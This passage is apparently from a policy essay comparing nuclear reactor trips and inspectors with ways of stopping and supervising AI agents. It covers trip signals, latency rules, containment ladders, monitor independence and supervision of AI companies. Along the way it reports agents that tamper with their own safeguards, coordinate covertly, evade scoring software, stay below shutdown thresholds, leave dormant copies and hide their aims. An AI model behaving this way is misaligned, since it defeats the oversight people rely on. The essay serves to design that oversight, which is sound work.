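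This is a good reason to study the analogy but a weaker reason to adopt any particular policy. Learning that a trip would not work for AI does not provide a way to stop an agent. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations or discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so sceptics are probably underrepresented among the 43.

### A measurement that tracks danger, and a limit for it

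Neutron flux is a good trip signal because it is physically linked to the fission rate, whereas a classifier's score has no such link to harm. If danger can't be measured, an AI company has no signal to trigger a trip.

A company could instead watch for a few events that computers record exactly, without trying to measure harm in general. Suppose an agent's job is to correct a web page. If it tries to open the file that holds a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the company can block it without judging its intentions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes measurable triggers for future networks of AI agents that trade services with one another. These triggers include a rapid rise in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools.

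Software can count all of these precisely, but these measures track danger much less closely than neutron flux tracks power. Transactions might double because of a holiday sale. An agent that gives a patient confident but wrong advice would not set off any of the triggers.

Choosing a setpoint also requires a limit to calculate it from. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered estimating the probability that a company loses control of the agents it uses internally, and concluded that every stage of the calculation fails. There is no established way to divide such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the figures.

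For some actions the limit can be zero. An agent in a sealed test environment has no legitimate reason to reach the open internet, so a company can set the trip at the first connection without calculating a threshold. But this works only for actions the company can forbid outright, and does not help decide how many transactions an hour are too many. Where thresholds may not be enough, Tomašev and colleagues suggest also tracking how agents' collective abilities grow over time, which is closer to what an inspector does.

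### Acting before the harm

Carlucci and colleagues used a method of safety analysis designed for accidents that can happen even when every component works. The analyst lists hazardous states and inverts each one to get a requirement. One hazard is that AI agents act faster than the people and software overseeing them can respond. Inverted, it becomes a rule about latency, or delay. For any action that affects safety, overseers must be able to detect a problem and intervene in less time than the AI system takes to act. Roughly:

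time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done

Reactor designers already follow a rule of this form when they choose an analytical limit.

Human review of coding agents inside AI companies is much too slow to meet the rule. According to the company documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, reviewers see flagged work about 30 minutes after a session ends. If an agent does something harmful in the first minute of a two-hour session, no reviewer sees it for almost two and a half hours.

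A faster switch solves only part of the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports NVIDIA's statement that its safety hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent trying to leave its boundary. That speed would help against a forbidden connection, but it would not have helped much in the ExploitBench test, where Fable's classifiers needed an average of 27 turns to detect an attack.

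A company that cannot speed up its oversight can slow down the agent instead. Carlucci and colleagues propose that when agents act faster than their overseers can keep up, the system should slow them down or hold back their outputs until the oversight catches up. An AI company can, for example, hold an email, a payment or a command to delete a file until a monitor has checked it. Reactor designers do not have this option because they cannot hold neutrons back while a monitor checks them.

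The delay depends on how many actions the company holds for review. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 actions on a job would be hard to undo. A two-second automatic check on each adds 20 seconds. If a person has to approve them one at a time and takes 30 minutes to respond, the job takes five hours longer. Companies can therefore check many actions automatically without much delay but can require human approval for only a few, and competition will tempt them to keep reducing the number of actions they hold.

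### A safe state after the stop

Engineers can predict roughly how much decay heat a reactor will produce after a trip, but they have no similar curve for the work a stopped agent leaves behind. Carlucci and colleagues list ways stopping an agent can fail or do harm. The agent may have started other processes that keep running, deleted the old version of a database before writing the new one, or locked a shared file, which then blocks other programs. Stopping the agent may also harm a hospital or payments company that relies on it more than the fault would.

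The usual answer is to restrict what an agent can do before shutting it down. *MI9* (2025), a proposed framework for governing agents while they run, would first revoke permissions or replace tools with safer versions, such as one that can read files but not change them. It would terminate an agent only for critical violations that milder steps fail to contain. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes a similar "containment ladder", with formal guarantees about how interruption will work, so that auditors can check a company's performance against them.

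Tomašev and colleagues apply the same idea to whole networks. Their circuit breakers start by raising transaction costs or limiting the activity of particular agents, and can escalate to pausing all non-essential agents. Someone would have to decide before an emergency which agents are essential. A graduated response also needs a way to skip steps, because an agent about to wipe a live system should be stopped immediately, without first being warned or slowed down. Reactors also have milder steps, such as rod blocks, which never delay a trip.

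Agents that delegate work to other agents are harder to stop, since an overseer may have to act on each of them. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an arrangement in which each sub-agent's credentials derive from those of whoever delegated the work, so revoking one credential also disables all those derived from it. The overseer doesn't have to find every sub-agent, just as a reactor operator doesn't have to push in every control rod, because cutting power to the magnets that hold the rods up drops them all. But Carlucci and colleagues point out that a process may keep using a stored credential issued before the revocation.

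*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a Chinese risk framework in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that being able to stop an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its effects. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back a leaked password. This is another reason to hold irreversible actions before they take effect.

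Restarting a halted AI system also needs rules. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, a halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and the system returns to full operation only after overseers have classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Nuclear plants have had to follow a similar procedure since Salem, and the scheme would fill a gap that Perez found in all forty AI laws and policies he surveyed.

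### A monitor separate from the system it watches

A reactor's protection system must stay reliable when the ordinary controls fail, but AI monitors are often language models much like the agents they watch. Carlucci and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged its internal coding agents can read the documentation and code of their own safeguards, and might try to modify them.

Independence can also be lost without any attempt to cheat. An agent writes code and tests, a reviewer accepts them, and the next agent treats them as the standard to follow. Any bias in the agents' judgement gradually becomes part of the tests that are supposed to expose it. Human reviewers also become less independent, because they read the agent's explanation along with the code and tend to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it afresh. Carlucci and colleagues derived these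 patterns from public documents about a generic company. The patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown how often they occur.

Companies can at least put the monitor and the off switch out of the agent's reach. NVIDIA's hardware runs the monitor separately from the computer that hosts the agent. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's guidance on agents recommends designs that prevent an agent from halting or tampering with a user's attempt to shut it down. Tomašev and colleagues also propose withholding the details of monitoring from the agents.

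These measures protect against tampering but not against blind spots that the monitor and the agent share. Inspectors must be exempt from the secrecy, because they can't check a monitor without knowing how it works.

### A system that adapts to its safeguards

An AI system might learn which thresholds trigger a shutdown and stay just below them, which a reactor cannot do. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) compares automatic circuit breakers for AI with reactor trips and stock-market halts, but recommends them only for accidental loss of control, such as when agents compete for a resource so quickly that they exhaust it before anyone can intervene. Disconnecting the agents from each other stops this.

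An AI system deliberately working against its overseers would adapt to the breaker. For that case, Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and even power supplies. These might not end the danger, because the system could leave dormant copies that restart once people relax the restrictions.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July already showed some ability to adapt. Perez reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate, set up their own message board and tried to evade the software that scored their work. Hugging Face still shut them out.

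Adaptation matters less if the agent cannot get around the safeguard. An agent that knows its payments wait for approval gains little from that knowledge unless it can deceive the approver. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) explores a more radical idea, an AI that wants to be shut down. Its designers would keep it in an inner sandbox with a simple shutdown button just outside. Any worrying ability, such as gaining free access to the web, should also let the AI reach the button or trigger a shutdown directly, so that an AI that became more dangerous would switch itself off.

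An AI that wanted to be shut down would move towards safety by default, like control rods that drop when the power fails. But its designers would have to anticipate every worrying ability and provide a route to shutdown for each one. They would also have to instil the wish to be shut down reliably, which is itself an alignment problem. A trip can be only one layer of protection for systems that can plan around their safeguards.

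### Supervision without a site

A resident inspector can walk up to most of a plant's equipment, but an AI model may run as thousands of copies in several data centres while the people responsible for it work from home. An inspector with a desk at the company's headquarters might see little besides staff working at computers.

Michael Bennett accepts this and argues that the essential part of the nuclear model is continuous, dedicated supervision, not physical presence. Supervisors need wide rights to information and discretion over how to use it. They should receive information continuously instead of at fixed inspections, and the same people should follow one company closely enough to understand it. Whether they also have an office there is a practical question.

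Bennett considers finance the better model for AI because bank supervisors can do almost all their work remotely. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Software also scans records of all transactions in American securities markets for signs of manipulation. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. One American banking regulator tends to station its staff inside banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI supervisors would need to be on site mainly to examine a model's internal workings, because sending those off site would make them easier to steal.

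The record of the resident inspectors partly supports this view. The insiders who reported sleeping staff at Peach Bottom did not go through a resident. Workers need someone outside the company to tell, but that person does not have to work at the plant. However, the resident who questioned the valve repair at Davis-Besse had to know about it before workers finished. For AI, the equivalent would be joining the meeting or chat channel where staff decide how to respond to an alert. A supervisor can do that remotely if the company is required to allow it.

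Identical copies of a model can be easier to inspect than reactor parts. Two valves of the same type wear differently, but a fault in a model's weights appears in every identical copy, so a supervisor has to find it only once. The tools and instructions that customers add will still vary, and a supervisor at the AI company may never see them.

After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that supervisors who examined banks one at a time had neglected the risks that arose between them. Supervisors responded with stress tests and reviews of a single theme across many banks. Similarly, a supervisor assigned only to OpenAI in July 2026 would not have seen Hugging Face's alerts. Bennett also warns that nuclear power and finance may be supervised so intensively partly for political reasons, so their example does not prove that this is the best arrangement.

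### Discretion where standards are missing

An NRC inspector can check a valve's position against a written requirement. Supervisors of AI would have few requirements that definite. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, treats this lack as a reason for government supervision. Rigid rules would probably go out of date quickly, whereas supervisors can learn about the technology before deciding what to require.

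Wills would start with a law that prohibits certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results. They could ask for more information, observe internal meetings and interview staff. At first they might do little more than pass on good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

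Officials with wide discretion and no settled standards could act arbitrarily, which Wills lists among the drawbacks. The hurried withdrawal of Fable 5 is a warning, although the officials behind it were using export controls rather than a system of supervision. Supervisors who already knew the model and its safeguards might have judged the report better. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervisors in other industries often use their power effectively even though their accountability is sometimes limited.

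Supervisors could also adopt standards for how a company oversees its models before anyone agrees on how safe a model should be. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the share of activity that monitors cover, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to security restrictions, and the volume of agent-written code for each human reviewer. The public would get summaries, and a designated auditor would get the full data. If the response time doubled in six months, a supervisor would have good reason to ask why.

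A supervisor could answer some questions without any data. In the companies' published safety policies and the applicable laws, Carlucci and colleagues found a named executive who could authorise temporary internal use of a model before its full audit, but nobody named with the authority to pause or restrict it. A company may have given someone that authority without saying so publicly, and a supervisor could find out in an afternoon.

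### Expertise, capture and the number of companies

Close supervision is expensive, but few AI companies would need it. Bennett counts three to six frontier companies in the United States, compared with 54 nuclear plants. A team of 20 at each of six companies would total 120 people, fewer than the roughly 150 resident inspectors the NRC employed in 2022. The number of companies could grow as advanced models become cheaper to reproduce, and Bennett suggests lighter supervision for smaller developers if that happens.

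Stein, Gandhi and colleagues give a somewhat larger figure in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They compared auditing in nine high-risk settings and estimated, as what they call a rough first approximation, that public bodies might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

Hiring these people may be harder than paying for the posts, because AI companies offer much higher salaries. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions in the public interest will attract some candidates. Stein and colleagues would use scarce public experts mainly for safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could do much of the other work, including governance and security audits. Stein and colleagues based this proposal on how other industries divide the work, and they did not measure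 which arrangements prevented the most harm.

Supervision also makes regulatory capture more likely, as Bennett acknowledges. Supervisors may hope for a job at the company, or may come to see its problems as its staff do. They use their discretion largely in private, so outsiders have trouble noticing capture. Wills's remedies, which Bennett adopts, include rotating supervisors at least every five years, making them wait several years before joining a company they oversaw, and examining the same issue at several companies.

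There are only a handful of AI companies, so rotation would soon send supervisors back to one they knew, and they would carry knowledge of each company's methods to its rivals. Examining one issue at several companies seems more promising. At Davis-Besse, the senior resident overlooked the boric acid partly because he trusted the company's plans. A team studying boric acid at a dozen plants would have had less reason to trust those plans and more examples to compare.

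### Failures that last seconds, days or years

Many of these objections are weaker if each safeguard has to deal only with failures slow enough for it to affect. The speed of a failure then decides which safeguard to use:

| Time until serious harm | Example | What could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An agent issues a command to delete a live database | An automatic block, or a hold on the command |
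| Minutes to hours | An agent copies files it does not need | Automatic loss of permissions, then a person on duty |
| Days to weeks | Agents work their way into another company's systems | Staff with authority to stop them, and a supervisor whom the staff must inform |
| Months to years | A company's safeguards gradually weaken | Supervisors who follow trends and can require changes |

People may fail to act even when they have enough time. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The case was unusual, but it is a reason to restrict a suspect agent automatically first and to name the person who must then decide what to do.

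The attack on Hugging Face lasted for days and followed weeks of warning signs. An automatic stop at the first forbidden connection might have prevented it, and so might a supervisor who asked in June why nobody had followed up on those signs.

Inspectors have the clearest advantage over trips in the slowest failures in the table. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could drift over weeks and months. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and leave them in place, and they remove alerts that have never found anything. Agents write more code, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them weaken the safeguards. This is a slow common-cause failure, and a trip can't correct it because the trip's own settings drift too.

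When a company replaces a model, its monitors are out of date overnight, but nothing may go wrong for weeks. Supervisors should therefore inspect whenever a company changes a model, including models it uses internally, as well as at fixed intervals. If AI development keeps accelerating, as METR found it was at Anthropic, failures that now take years to develop may take months, and supervisors will have to rely more on automatic reports to keep up.

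### Failures that neither would catch

A model might hide its aims so well that its written reasoning looks innocent and each of its actions is permitted. Neither a monitor that blocks actions nor a supervisor who reads the same records would then detect the problem. Detecting it would require examining the model's internal workings in a way the model could not anticipate.

Other failures could happen where there is no company to supervise. If someone steals a model, or a developer releases its weights for anyone to download, the people running the copies may remove its safeguards. Hatz reports the view that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. Agents from different companies could also combine their skills to do things none could do alone. Tomašev and colleagues warn there may be no clear moment when this happens, and each company's monitors and supervisors would see only part of it.

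The slowest failure may be a gradual loss of human control, as societies come to depend on AI for work that people no longer know how to do. Gruetzemacher classes this as accidental and so assigns it to circuit breakers, which seems a poor match. There is no particular moment at which a breaker should act, and switching off systems that people completely depend on could itself be a disaster. A supervisor might notice hospitals or banks giving up their manual alternatives, but each could be acting lawfully and for good reasons. Bennett leaves such trends to legislators.
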